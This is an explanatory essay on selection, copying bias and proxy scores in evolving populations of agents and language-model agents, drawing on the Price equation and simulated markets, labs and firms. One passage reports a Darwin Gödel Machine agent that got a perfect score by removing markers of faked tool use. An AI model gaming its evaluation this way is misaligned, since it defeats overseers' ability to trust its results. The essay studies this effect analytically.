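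Other work trains models to learn better from teachers. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds on Cook and colleagues' ideas by turning fine-tuning tasks into lessons in which a student model learns to use a teacher's comments.

### How much selection accumulation needs

Successful agents had more influence in both the tournament and the chains of reinforcement learners. Bourahla and colleagues tested whether improvement over generations depends on that extra influence.

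The simulation had 40 agents that made decisions about objects with four features. Each type of object had one correct decision out of six. An agent's knowledge was a set of concepts that sorted objects into groups and assigned a decision to each. Agents met in pairs and compared decisions, and if they disagreed, one of them refined its concepts and adopted the other's decision. Nobody told them which decision was correct. At regular intervals, the simulation removed the older half of the population and added children, who learned from examples that two parents had labelled, including any they had labelled wrongly.

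When agents didn't learn from peers, their accuracy depended heavily on how parents were chosen. Choosing parents at random produced no improvement over the generations. Choosing the two most successful agents raised final accuracy by about 16 percentage points over random choice, and giving agents with higher income a better chance of becoming parents raised it by about 11. When agents did learn from peers, accuracy was higher under all three rules for choosing parents, and the differences between the rules were too small to distinguish from chance.

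The paper's title is accurate if "strong selection" means strict selection of parents, but peer learning also involved selection. When two agents disagreed, their past rewards determined which one gave way, so peer learning was payoff-biased. Better knowledge could spread through the population before any agent became a parent. By the time agents reproduced, a random parent knew most of what the best parent knew.

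Peer learning also needs time. When no agents were replaced, average accuracy reached about 84%. Replacing half the population every 20,001 interactions raised this to 91%, even with random parents, because newcomers disrupted agreements on wrong decisions. With replacement every 5,001 interactions, accuracy was only about 70%, because agents died before good knowledge had spread.

The amount of teaching that worked best also depended on the length of a generation. With short generations, children whose parents labelled every type of object reached 82%, compared with 63% for children who started with random concepts. With long generations, the children who started with random concepts did better, reaching 95% compared with 86%. Complete teaching passed on the parents' mistakes, while random concepts added variety and the children had enough time to learn the rest from others. Cook and colleagues'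 overly accurate oracles caused a similar problem by discouraging exploration.

In other models, selection among parents drives accumulation, and chance in learning supplies the differences that selection needs. Suppose each newcomer retains 90% of its parent's knowledge and adds 1 unit on average, so that knowledge would normally level off at 10 units. Now let the amount it adds vary at random with a standard deviation of 3, and let the expected number of children be proportional to an agent's knowledge. Knowledgeable agents are then over-represented among parents. If average knowledge in the population is E and its variance is V, the average parent, counted once per child, knows

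E + V / E.

Learning from parents raises the starting point of the next generation. In a large population, average knowledge settles at about 24 units instead of 10, although individual learning is no better on average than before. Agents in this model don't choose teachers by score, but those that have children tend to know more than average, so a newcomer does better to learn from a parent than from a random adult of the parent's generation. If knowledge helped agents survive rather than reproduce, every surviving adult would be a better-than-average teacher.

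Selection can even favour more variable learning in such a model, because it has a larger effect on a lineage whose members differ more. Chance here gives an agent knowledge that it can pass on, as lucky exploration does in population based training, whereas an error in the agent's score can't be passed on.

The two results are compatible. In both, knowledge improves because better-informed agents have more influence on the next generation, either as peers or as parents. In Bourahla and colleagues' experiments, the only case without improvement was the one with random parents and no peer learning, where better-informed agents had no extra influence.

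### When learning hides inherited differences

Learning can also shield inherited differences from selection, which is called the hiding effect. Suppose two agents start with inherited qualities of 40 and 60, and learning closes half of each agent's distance to 100. They end up at 70 and 80, so the gap falls from 20 points to 10. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the agent with the better inheritance wins 76% of comparisons, compared with 92% without learning.

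In the Baldwin effect, by contrast, learning sharpens selection. In Hinton and Nowlan's example, an agent earns a reward only if all 20 of its switches are set correctly. Without learning, an agent that inherits ten correct settings scores no better than one that inherits five. If each agent can try random settings of its remaining switches 1,000 times, the agent with ten correct settings finds the answer about 62% of the time and the agent with five about 3% of the time, so selection can favor the first.

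Both effects can occur in the same population at different times. In *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, Marriott and Chebib (2014) simulated agents that gathered resources from sites, up to 50 a day. Each agent had a fixed genome, which its offspring inherited, and a memory, which started as a copy of the genome but could change through learning. They compared populations whose agents couldn't learn, could learn only individually, or could also share what they had learned.

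By day 1,500, the best behaviour scored 34 without learning, 45 with individual learning and 48 with both individual and social learning. The best genomes scored 34 without learning but only 30 in both populations that learned, because learning had made good genes less necessary. Over the next 8,500 days, when only difficult improvements remained, the individual learners' genomes improved by 12 points and the others by 10. An agent with better genes had less to learn and performed well earlier in life, so selection favoured it. The social learners' genomes showed no such acceleration, perhaps because newcomers could soon pick up good behaviour from others.

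An apparent hiding effect can have another cause. In *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Marriott and Chebib (2016) placed similar agents in a spatial environment where they had to meet to breed or exchange behaviours. Genetic change per day was slower among agents with social learning, which at first looked like hiding. But these agents also had generations about twice as long, and their genetic change per generation was slightly faster than that of the other agents.

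When agents copy from peers, learned behaviour can also evolve in a different direction from inherited behaviour. In the 2014 simulation, actions devoted to reproduction became more common in the social learners' genomes but less common in their learned routines. Time spent on reproduction helped spread an agent's genes but not its routine, because others copied routines for the resources they brought in. An inherited prompt and a shared set of notes could diverge in the same way if the prompt spreads through reproduction and the notes through imitation.

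### What language models change when they retell

Most of the models so far treat copying errors as random. When a language model retells or rewrites what it receives, as Vallinder and Hughes' agents did with strategies for the Donor Game, it can also shift the content in a consistent direction, which is called a copying bias.

In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), groups of ten agents passed stories to their neighbours for ten generations. The stories in each group became more alike and less like the originals. This happened fastest when every agent received stories from every other, more slowly when the group consisted of two cliques, and slowest when the agents formed a ring. The stories did not become more alike when agents were told to make them as different as possible. In a separate chain of 50 retellings, periods of stability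 alternated with sudden changes. The story stayed within one small range of variants from the 14th generation to the 41st, and the word "magic" persisted through almost the whole chain.

Perez and colleagues call these results preliminary, which seems right given only five simulations per condition. But the effect of the network has a clear explanation. When agents have many neighbours, they all draw on much the same stories, so a popular element spreads everywhere and alternatives disappear. A ring preserves variety for longer, but it also delays the spread of improvements.

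Growing similarity doesn't by itself show that the models prefer particular content. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested this by starting separate chains from 20 very different texts written by people. Each chain ran for 50 retellings, and the researchers measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the text at every step. They then fitted a line through the results:

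final value = intercept + slope × initial value.

If the slope is 1 and the intercept is zero, the text keeps its original value for the property. If the slope is zero, all chains end at the same expected value wherever they started, and that value is an attractor. For example, with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2, only a text that starts at 0.125 would keep its value, and texts that start above or below 0.125 would end closer to it.

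The pull towards an attractor was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, such as when a model was asked to continue a text rather than rephrase it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for length. Changes that were negligible after one retelling often added up, so the final texts differed significantly from those after the first retelling. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the positions of the attractors varied with the model and its fine-tuning, so the exact values probably don't carry over to current systems.

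*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar behaviour in text that models repeatedly paraphrased or translated. When the model always chose the most probable next word, the text typically settled into a fixed form or a short cycle of versions. With other settings, it could keep diverging. More random output can therefore preserve variety, but it also makes it harder to pass on a method unchanged.

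The loss of variety in rewritten methods is a more direct problem for a society that evolves. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to alter small programs that control an agent on a grid. Each chain had 300 successive alterations, and every valid alteration became the next parent, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the alterations returned to a program structure that had already appeared in the same chain. Most of the remaining changes swapped details, such as left for right. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program didn't converge in a comparable way.

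The effect appeared in every condition Gurkan and colleagues tried, though its strength varied with the model and the wording of the request. The figures may overstate the loss of useful variety in prompts or longer programs, because their programming language was deliberately small and programs with the same structure can still behave differently. Even so, a designer can't assume that a language model will supply new variation indefinitely. If every rewrite tends towards the same few forms, agents will come to resemble one another whichever parents score highest.

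## Telling selection apart from biased copying and chance

Suppose the agents in a simulated society grow more generous over ten generations. Selection may have favored generous agents, so that they left more copies than stingy ones. But the language model that writes each newcomer's prompt may also add a little generosity whoever the parent is, or a few generous agents may have left more copies by luck. The average rises in all three cases, so a designer can't identify the cause from the average alone. The cause matters because a new scoring rule changes only the effect of selection. A copying bias continues until someone changes the rewriting step, and a rise caused by luck probably won't happen again.

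### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applied it to culture in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, and w is its fitness, the number of copies it leaves, including itself if it survives. Δz is the average trait value of those copies minus the agent's own. A bar marks an average over the population. The first term, selection, contains the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, copying bias, averages the changes that happen during copying, with each agent counted once for every copy it leaves.

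Suppose four agents donate 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their resources. The agents at 40% and 60% survive, and each adds a child that donates 10 points more than its parent. The new population donates 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, so the average rises from 45% to 55%. Both survivors have a fitness of 2, the other two agents have a fitness of 0, and average fitness is 1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

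(2 × 40 + 2 × 60) / 4 − 1 × 45 = 5.

Each survivor is unchanged and its child is 10 points higher, so Δz is 5 for both survivors. The second term is therefore (2 × 5 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 5. Selection and copying bias each account for half of the rise.

The Price equation holds for any population because it only rearranges definitions. Critics have compared it to the advice that a football team can win by scoring more goals than its opponents. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) agrees that the equation predicts nothing, but values it as a general definition of selection.

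The first term also includes the effects of chance. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, pointed out that the equation is exact only once everyone has reproduced. If the designer had removed two of the four agents at random, all six possible pairs of survivors would have been equally likely, and two of those pairs give a covariance of 5 or more. So chance alone would produce a "selection" term at least this large a third of the time.

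The usual remedy is to define fitness as the number of copies an agent can expect to leave, which a designer can estimate by repeating the run. This is enough when the number of places is fixed, as in most simulated societies. If the population size varies by chance, selection is slightly stronger than this measure implies. In Rice's example, one agent leaves 0 or 1 copies and the other leaves 1 or 2, with equal odds. The better type's share rises from 50% to 79% on average, compared with 75% in a very large population with the same odds.

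A noisy score can make unbiased copying look biased. In the earlier example where the designer keeps the top half of a population, the winners lead by 3.6 points in score but only 0.7 points in quality. If the designer uses the scores as the trait, the first term is +3.6. The copies score only 0.7 points above the old average, so the second term is −2.9, and copying appears to have made the agents worse. In fact the copying was perfect, and the drop is regression to the mean. The designer can avoid this error by measuring the trait on tests that weren't used for selection.

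### Control runs without selection

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations to show how misleading a trend can be. Each newcomer learned from five singers of the previous generation, and the trait was song complexity, meaning how unpredictable a song was. In the first simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot a few of the surprising details. In the third, singers with more complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that complexity still fell. The three complexity curves look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first simulation and complexity in the third.

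Biologists can usually infer selection from a steady trend because errors in DNA copying have almost no consistent direction. People and language models do change what they copy in consistent directions, so a trend in what they pass on could come from selection or from biased copying. Nettle cites an experiment on disgusting stories that measured the two effects separately, by recording which stories people chose to read and how they changed a story when they retold it. Both the choices and the changes favoured disgust.

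A chain of rewritings isolates copying bias most completely. Each text has exactly one descendant, so the covariance is zero by construction and no text leaves extra copies by chance. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains, a request for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 program structures over 300 alterations, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as the conventional method. Some similar-sounding requests also produced very different results, so a designer has to measure copying bias with the same model and instruction that the society uses.

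A neutral condition keeps the population and the rewriting step but chooses at random which agents are removed and which become parents, so it shows both drift and copying bias. Repeating it separates the two, because drift raises the average in some runs and lowers it in others, while a copying bias tends to move it the same way in every run. To match a real run most closely, the neutral condition would remove the same number of agents each round, but at random.

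Another check is to start every agent with the same prompt. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* explains that selection needs differences within the population, but people can change what they learn in a consistent direction even without such differences. So if a trait shifts in the first round of rewriting, selection can't be the cause.

A designer can also keep selection and replace the rewriting model with an ordinary program. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) did this for a lineage of self-copying models that carried a small controller. With the language model making changes under selection, the controller's score rose from 0.475 to 0.94 in 55 steps. The score took about 65 steps to reach 0.95 in 30 simulated lineages where a program made the changes. The language model therefore contributed little to the speed of improvement.

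### Two payment rules and a neutral condition

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a copying bias in the Donor Game. Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition in their arithmetic market to separate such a bias from selection. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the accuracy version, with its payment of 100 units and its fine of 500, an agent that is right with probability a makes an average profit of

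100 − 500 × (1 − a) = 500a − 400

units a round, and breaks even at 80% correct. In the token version, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, whether or not its answer was right.

The founding agents were well below break-even under both rules. In the accuracy market, the average founding agent answered 37% correctly and lost about 215 units a round. By the final round, accuracy had reached 94% and the average profit was 70 units, so few agents were still at risk of bankruptcy. In the token market, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, enough to use up its starting balance in 17 rounds, and agents were still being removed.

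The accuracy market chose parents by ranking agents on profit per round. This score was noisy because a newcomer with one lucky right answer had the same perfect record as an agent with 20 right answers in a row.

The neutral condition had no payments, and the program replaced two random agents in each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of arithmetic problems in all three.

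| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

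Neither change in the neutral condition was statistically significant after correction for the experiment's twelve tests. The rise in accuracy was significant at the usual threshold before correction (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, the lack of significance for a 29-point rise is not good evidence that copying bias was absent. The rewriting model probably tends to make these prompts more elaborate, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule this out.

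The accuracy market rose 57 points and ended 27 points above the neutral condition (p = 0.041). That gap is less than half of the rise, but it may understate the effect of selection because the neutral condition replaced agents nearly three times as often, so its prompts went through much more rewriting. If the copying bias is proportional to the number of replacements, it would explain only about 11 of the 57 points.

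Token use also rose in the accuracy market, but the final level wasn't significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.212), so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute this rise to selection. More accurate answers may well need more tokens, but rewriting alone could have produced much of the increase.

The evidence for selection is much stronger in the token market, because the copying bias seems to have worked against selection there, as in Nettle's third simulation. Accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level. Compared with the neutral condition, it ended 57 points lower, and token use ended 223 tokens lower.

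These comparisons assume that rewriting has the same effect in every condition, which is doubtful. A model might lengthen a terse prompt and shorten a long one, so the bias would depend on how selection had already changed prompt length. Because the program recorded every newcomer's parent, a researcher could instead retest parents and children and calculate both terms of the Price equation for each round. This would be much harder in the Donor Game, where each newcomer reads advice from six survivors and nobody records how much the newcomer takes from each.

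### Why accuracy fell when only tokens cost money

The token market didn't reward wrong answers, so accuracy fell only because the prompts that saved tokens also suppressed the agents' written working. Some contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Across the 1,751 agents, average token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create the link.

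Token use and accuracy are correlated traits, which means that selection on one also moves the other. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to measure selection on such traits, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits them with inspiring a large number of field studies. The equation for the response is

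Δz̄ = Gβ,

where Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how relative fitness changes with each trait while the others stay constant. G is a table of the traits' inherited variances and covariances. As Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows, the equation extends the breeder's equation to several traits and follows from Price's covariance. For token use T and accuracy A, it becomes

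ΔT = G_TT × β_T + G_TA × β_A

ΔA = G_TA × β_T + G_AA × β_A.

Suppose the standard deviation is 100 tokens for inherited token use and 30 points for inherited accuracy, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The inherited variances are then 10,000 and 900, and the covariance is 0.8 × 100 × 30 = 2,400. If every extra 100 tokens reduces relative fitness by 0.2 and accuracy has no direct effect on fitness, β_T is −0.002 and β_A is zero. In one generation, token use falls by 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 tokens and accuracy falls by 2,400 × 0.002 = 4.8 points.

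To keep accuracy constant, the designer has to reward it directly. The accuracy equation gives β_A = 4.8/900, or about 0.0053, so every extra 10 points of accuracy must add about 0.053 to relative fitness. Token use then falls by 7.2 tokens a generation instead of 20. The designer can still select for shorter answers, but only through differences in length that don't affect accuracy, such as those due to unnecessary politeness.

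Price's covariance can't separate direct from indirect selection. It is negative for accuracy in the token market, as it would be if the market penalized correct answers directly. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain that selection gradients can separate the two, but only among the traits that a researcher has measured. If short prompts also made agents less willing to admit uncertainty, an analysis of only tokens and accuracy would miss that effect.

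The 0.82 correlation describes what agents did, but the equation requires the inherited part of that relationship. Lande and Arnold distinguished selection within a generation from the response in the next, which depends on inheritance. Many of the 1,751 agents were also close relatives, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated agents would. The relationship also isn't linear. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by about 0.44 points for each extra token, but in the token market it fell by only 0.18 points for each token saved, probably because many agents' accuracy was already close to zero.

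The correlation also depends on the set-up. Pilgrim and colleagues turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, and the only tool they describe giving it was one for submitting answers. With a calculator, an agent could give a short, correct answer, and a charge for tokens might not reduce accuracy. They chose the task because the link between showing working and accuracy was already well known, but designers can't rely on knowing every such link in advance.

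A lineage can also lose a useful part because its score doesn't depend on that part. In another lineage from *Self-Replicating Language Models*, selection for copying with less computation reduced the operations per copy from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. In the process, the model lost its attention layer, which relates different parts of a text to one another, but it could still copy itself.

### Lineages and lost variety

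Because every new agent had one parent, Pilgrim and colleagues could trace the final populations back to their founders. All 20 agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten token-market runs and in none of the neutral runs.

One lineage can also take over the whole population by chance, but this usually takes much longer. With one random replacement at a time, a population of 20 needs about 360 replacements on average before everyone shares a founder, whereas a token-market run had about 50. Many agents probably went bankrupt together in the fifth round, which speeds up the loss of lineages, but several lineages would still have survived if those agents had been chosen at random. By the same calculation, drift should leave about six lineages in the neutral condition, close to the 6.7 that remained.

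Selection reduced variety in the accuracy market more than a direct comparison with the neutral condition shows. The market lost only slightly more variety than the neutral condition, ending with 5.1 lineages, but it replaced far fewer agents. Random removal at that slower rate would probably have left between seven and ten lineages.

Fewer than 20 newcomers joined in a typical accuracy-market run, so the average agent in the final population was probably only about one rewriting away from a founder. Much of the rise to 94% may therefore have come from spreading founding prompts that already worked well rather than from improving them. A comparison with the best founder would show how much the later rewriting added.

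Lost variety also limits future adaptation. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Once one lineage fills the population, the differences between founders are gone, and selection can act only on the variation the rewriting model adds. If the token market started to fine wrong answers after round 25, the founding prompts that asked for careful working would mostly have disappeared, and the rewriting model would have to produce something similar from instructions to stay silent. The drift towards elaboration in the neutral condition suggests that it could, but nobody has tested how long this would take.

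A takeover also spreads everything else in the winning founder's prompt. If that founder used a formal tone, most of the final population may be formal too, even if tone has no effect on tokens or accuracy. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Within one run, it looks the same as a correlation that comes from the model itself, but in other runs the winning founder will often have a different tone. Every token-market run ended with lower accuracy than every accuracy-market run, which is consistent enough to rule out hitchhiking as the main explanation for the fall in accuracy.

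### How far the result extends

Pilgrim and colleagues say their experiment demonstrates one set of sufficient conditions for evolution. They adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would evolve this way without tuning. They also used only one model and one kind of task.

The two markets differed in both their fines and their token charges, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up that applies both rules at once. The average agent from the end of the accuracy market would then lose 373 units a round, and the average agent from the end of the token market would lose 510. Selection between them should favour the agent that gives long, accurate answers, although either type would need a higher payment per answer to stay solvent. A token charge is therefore compatible with accurate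 agents if the penalty for errors is large enough.

The agents also never traded, talked or competed for the same customer. One agent's answers had no effect on another's balance, and agents competed only to become parents. This makes the cause of the collapse easier to identify and rules out collusion or strategy as an explanation. In a market where agents deal with one another, a trait's payoff can change as the trait spreads, so a selection gradient from the first round may be wrong by the tenth.

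## When the score measures the wrong thing

The token count in the arithmetic market was a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the quality a designer wants. More tests reduce a proxy's random error but don't bring what it measures closer to that quality, so a more precise proxy only speeds up selection for what it measures. Whether the population then gets better or worse depends on how agents can raise the score.

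### Omissions and harmful shortcuts

Suppose quality is the sum of skill and care, which vary independently across the population with a standard deviation of 2 points each. The score measures only skill, with a random error of 4 points, and the designer keeps the top half. Average skill then rises by about 0.7 points in one generation, as in the earlier example, while average care stays the same. The score omits half of what the designer wants, but quality still rises, and rises faster if the designer tests more.

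We can replace care with exaggeration, which also has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each point of exaggeration adds one point to the score and takes two points off quality. Skill and exaggeration contribute equally to the score, so selection raises both by the same amount, and quality falls overall.

| What the score does | Tests | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits care | One noisy test | +0.7 | +0.7 |
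| Omits care | No random error | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Rewards exaggeration | One noisy test | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Rewards exaggeration | No random error | +2.3 | −1.1 |

The score improves in every row, so a designer who looks only at the score can't tell that anything is wrong. Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed faked tool use.

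Leaving a trait out of the score can still do damage if something else erodes that trait. If each rewriting makes agents 0.3 points less careful and the score omits carefulness, selection does not counteract the loss. Quality keeps rising while skill improves by 0.7 points a generation, but quality starts to fall when skill levels off.

Price's covariance explains why exaggeration is worse. Selection raises quality only if agents with higher scores also tend to have higher quality. Here the covariance between score and quality is the variance of skill minus twice the variance of exaggeration, or 4 − 2 × 4 = −4.

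A proxy can start out useful and become harmful. If exaggeration initially has a standard deviation of only 1 point, the covariance is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, and selecting on the score raises quality. But as selection spreads the best methods, agents differ less in skill. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 1 point while agents keep finding new ways to exaggerate, the covariance becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and selecting on the same score lowers quality. A designer who checked the proxy against quality in the founding population would therefore have to repeat the check as the population changes.

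### Laboratories that publish the most

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, studied a proxy that matters in many scientific careers, the number of publications. They cite figures showing that newly hired evolutionary biologists at the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Their model contains no cheating, though people can inflate such measures deliberately. One group showed how easy this was by posting six fake papers that cited its work, which raised its citation scores on Google Scholar.

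The model has 100 laboratories. Each has a power W, which is its probability of detecting a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Effort reduces the false positive rate, the probability that a lab finds an effect that doesn't exist:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Effort also slows a lab down. In each time step, a lab with effort e starts a project with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Labs can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones, and each of these publications earns one point.

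After every time step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most points founds a new lab that inherits its methods. Each inherited trait has up to a 1% chance of changing slightly. No lab adjusts its methods to earn more points.

All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. If power stays at 0.8, the rules give these results for a single lab over 100 time steps:

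| Effort | False positive rate | Projects | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 63 | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 8 | 60 |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a lab that makes the minimum effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one with the starting effort of 75. When they held power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so every test gave a positive result and nine out of ten results were wrong.

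The careless labs also publish more true findings, eight instead of five. In the model, discovery therefore continues, but readers can no longer tell which findings to believe. This loss is serious if each finding guides a high-stakes decision, and smaller if someone can easily check the findings.

Smaldino and McElreath also examined 44 reviews of published studies from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of advice to use larger samples. This fits the claim that poor methods persist, but it doesn't show that they got worse. A lack of money for larger samples could also produce the same result. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the evidence isn't conclusive.

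### Why replication did so little

Replication, in which a lab repeats a published study, did surprisingly little to keep effort from falling. The model made replication attractive by letting labs publish every replication, for half a point each. A lab whose own finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. When replications initially made up 1% of projects and this share could evolve, it rose to only about 8%, and effort still fell. When the researchers fixed the share at 50%, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

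Smaldino and McElreath attribute this to the careless labs that always escape detection. They compared labs with efforts of 75 and 15 in a simpler model without evolution. With enough replication, the diligent labs could earn more on average, but the highest totals still belonged to careless labs whose false findings nobody had caught. The evolutionary model copies the best of ten labs, so it favours methods whose totals vary widely, as does any rule that copies only the top performers.

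The size of the literature probably matters too. Replicators choose at random from as many as a million recent results. Even if half of all projects are replications, 100 labs complete at most 5,000 of them in the 100 time steps a lab is expected to last. Once the literature is that large, a paper has at most a 0.5% chance of facing a replication while its lab exists. The expected penalty is then no more than half a point, while the paper earns a full point. Replications that targeted recent work would be a much stronger deterrent.

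A failed replication is also a noisy sign of carelessness. If a lab with an effort of 75 repeats the findings of an equally diligent lab, 47% of the replications fail, because 36% of those findings are false and the replicator misses a fifth of the true effects. If it repeats the findings of a lab with an effort of 15, 72% fail. As effort falls across all labs, the replicators become careless too, and at the minimum effort they would confirm two thirds of false findings.

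### When effort also finds better hypotheses

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by changing one assumption. In the original model, labs draw hypotheses blindly from a bag in which a fixed share is true, so effort can only reduce the number of positive results. Stewart and Plotkin assume that effort also helps a lab choose what to test, because it develops theory and reads earlier work. The probability that a hypothesis is true becomes

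(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e,

where b₀ is the probability at minimum effort and b₁ is the limit that greater effort approaches. With b₀ = 1% and b₁ = 25%, the probability is 13% at an effort of 2 and about 23% at an effort of 10.

A lab that cuts its effort now loses good hypotheses and may publish less. In simulations without replication, effort rose and the false positive rate stayed near the lowest level the field's methods allowed. But effort collapsed as before when all labs could effortlessly get hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, so better hypotheses protect good methods only if careless labs can't get them.

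Stewart and Plotkin also found that a second stable outcome always remains, in which labs make the minimum effort, call every hypothesis true, and so publish a paper from every project. In the simulations, the lowest possible false positive rate was 4%, so a diligent lab publishes from at most about 28% of its projects (25% from true hypotheses and 4% of the remaining 75%). The good outcome is stable despite producing fewer papers because new labs differ only slightly from their parents, and a slight cut in effort reduces output. A lab that jumped to the minimum would publish more than three times as many papers.

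This matters for societies of language-model agents because a model that rewrites a whole prompt can make a large jump. Limiting the rewriting step to small changes would make the good outcome safer, but it would also slow real improvements.

Stewart and Plotkin's analysis uses average payoffs instead of copying the best of ten labs, and replication alone still didn't prevent the decline, so the luck of the top labs can't fully explain why replication had a weak effect. A fixed rate of replication did help when combined with theory, by widening the range of conditions in which good methods were stable. But when labs could choose their own rate and failed replications carried a large penalty, replication disappeared.

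The degree to which effort improves the choice of hypotheses has to be measured, and it probably differs between fields. The disagreement also suggests that a designer can test any proxy by checking whether an agent that takes the harmful shortcut loses something else that the score rewards.

### Simulated firms and research careers

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two proxies in simulated firms. It cites press reports that some companies rank employees by how many AI tokens they use. In each simulated firm, language models played 12 employees who supervised an AI coding agent on 20 tasks per period for five periods. After each period, the firm replaced its three lowest-ranked employees with descendants of the three highest-ranked. Each descendant had a 20% chance of a change in one habit, such as giving examples or asking for alternatives.

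One firm ranked employees by token use, and the other ranked them by verified solutions per dollar of computing, with a slight preference for short repairs. The first firm spent $21,044 to produce work worth $7,802, while the second spent $5,623 to produce work worth $8,228.

Most of the difference in cost comes from an assumption about people's time. The accounts list a million output tokens at $1.10. Each task starts with 15 minutes of supervision at $80 an hour, or $20, and the estimated time grows with token use. Xu and colleagues describe the dollar figures as results of this scenario.

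The experiment doesn't isolate selection, because the firms also gave their employees different instructions. Employees in the token firm were told to prolong the interaction, while those in the outcome firm were told to stop once the solution was correct. Their costs would have differed even if nobody had been replaced. Five rounds of replacement would introduce only about three changed habits in each firm, so selection mostly altered the shares of the 12 founding styles. Xu and colleagues also appear to have run only one firm under each rule, so chance may have decided which styles spread. A better test would combine each set of instructions with each ranking rule, and add firms that dismiss employees at random.

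Verified solutions per dollar is also an imperfect proxy. In separate experiments without selection, supervisors given the outcome instructions solved about as many software tasks as those given the token instructions (48.2% and 48.8%) and used less than half the tokens. But they solved only 25% of the hardest tasks, compared with 39.8% for the token group, because they sometimes accepted a faulty repair that another check would have caught.

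A ratio can reward this kind of early stopping even when more work would pay off. Suppose one employee solves 50% of tasks at $1 per attempt and another solves 60% at $1.50. The first ranks higher, with 0.5 solutions per dollar against 0.4. But if each solution is worth $40, the first earns the firm a net $19 per attempt and the second $22.50. Ranking employees by value minus cost would avoid the mistake.

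Xu and colleagues also propose a contract that fines employees for approving faulty work. The fine multiplied by the chance of detection should equal the damage. If a fault does $200 of damage and audits catch 5% of faults, the fine has to be $4,000. By the same arithmetic, a 100-point penalty can be too weak when replications are rare. In a calculation that applied the contract to work the agents had already produced, weekly deliveries of faulty work fell from 61.3 to 2.9, but deliveries of correct work also fell, from 38.3 to 19.4. The calculation assumes that employees have a fairly informative signal of which work is faulty.

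In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger research system called SUTO. Language-model researchers choose topics, submit papers, review one another's submissions and apply for grants over simulated years, and they leave when their budgets run out. In worlds with only university researchers, doubling the number of papers they could submit per project raised accepted output by 63% to 69%, which would look like a success to a designer who counted only papers. But with a fixed supply of grants, the share of the original researchers still active in year ten fell from 39% to 24%.

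Removal also changed the mix of researchers. By year ten, 41% of those who preferred distant new topics were still active, compared with about 53% of those who explored nearby topics or stayed with familiar ones. If the three types had started in equal numbers, the distant explorers' share would have fallen from 33% to 28%. The distant explorers were at first more likely than the others to stay active, so early results would have misled a designer.

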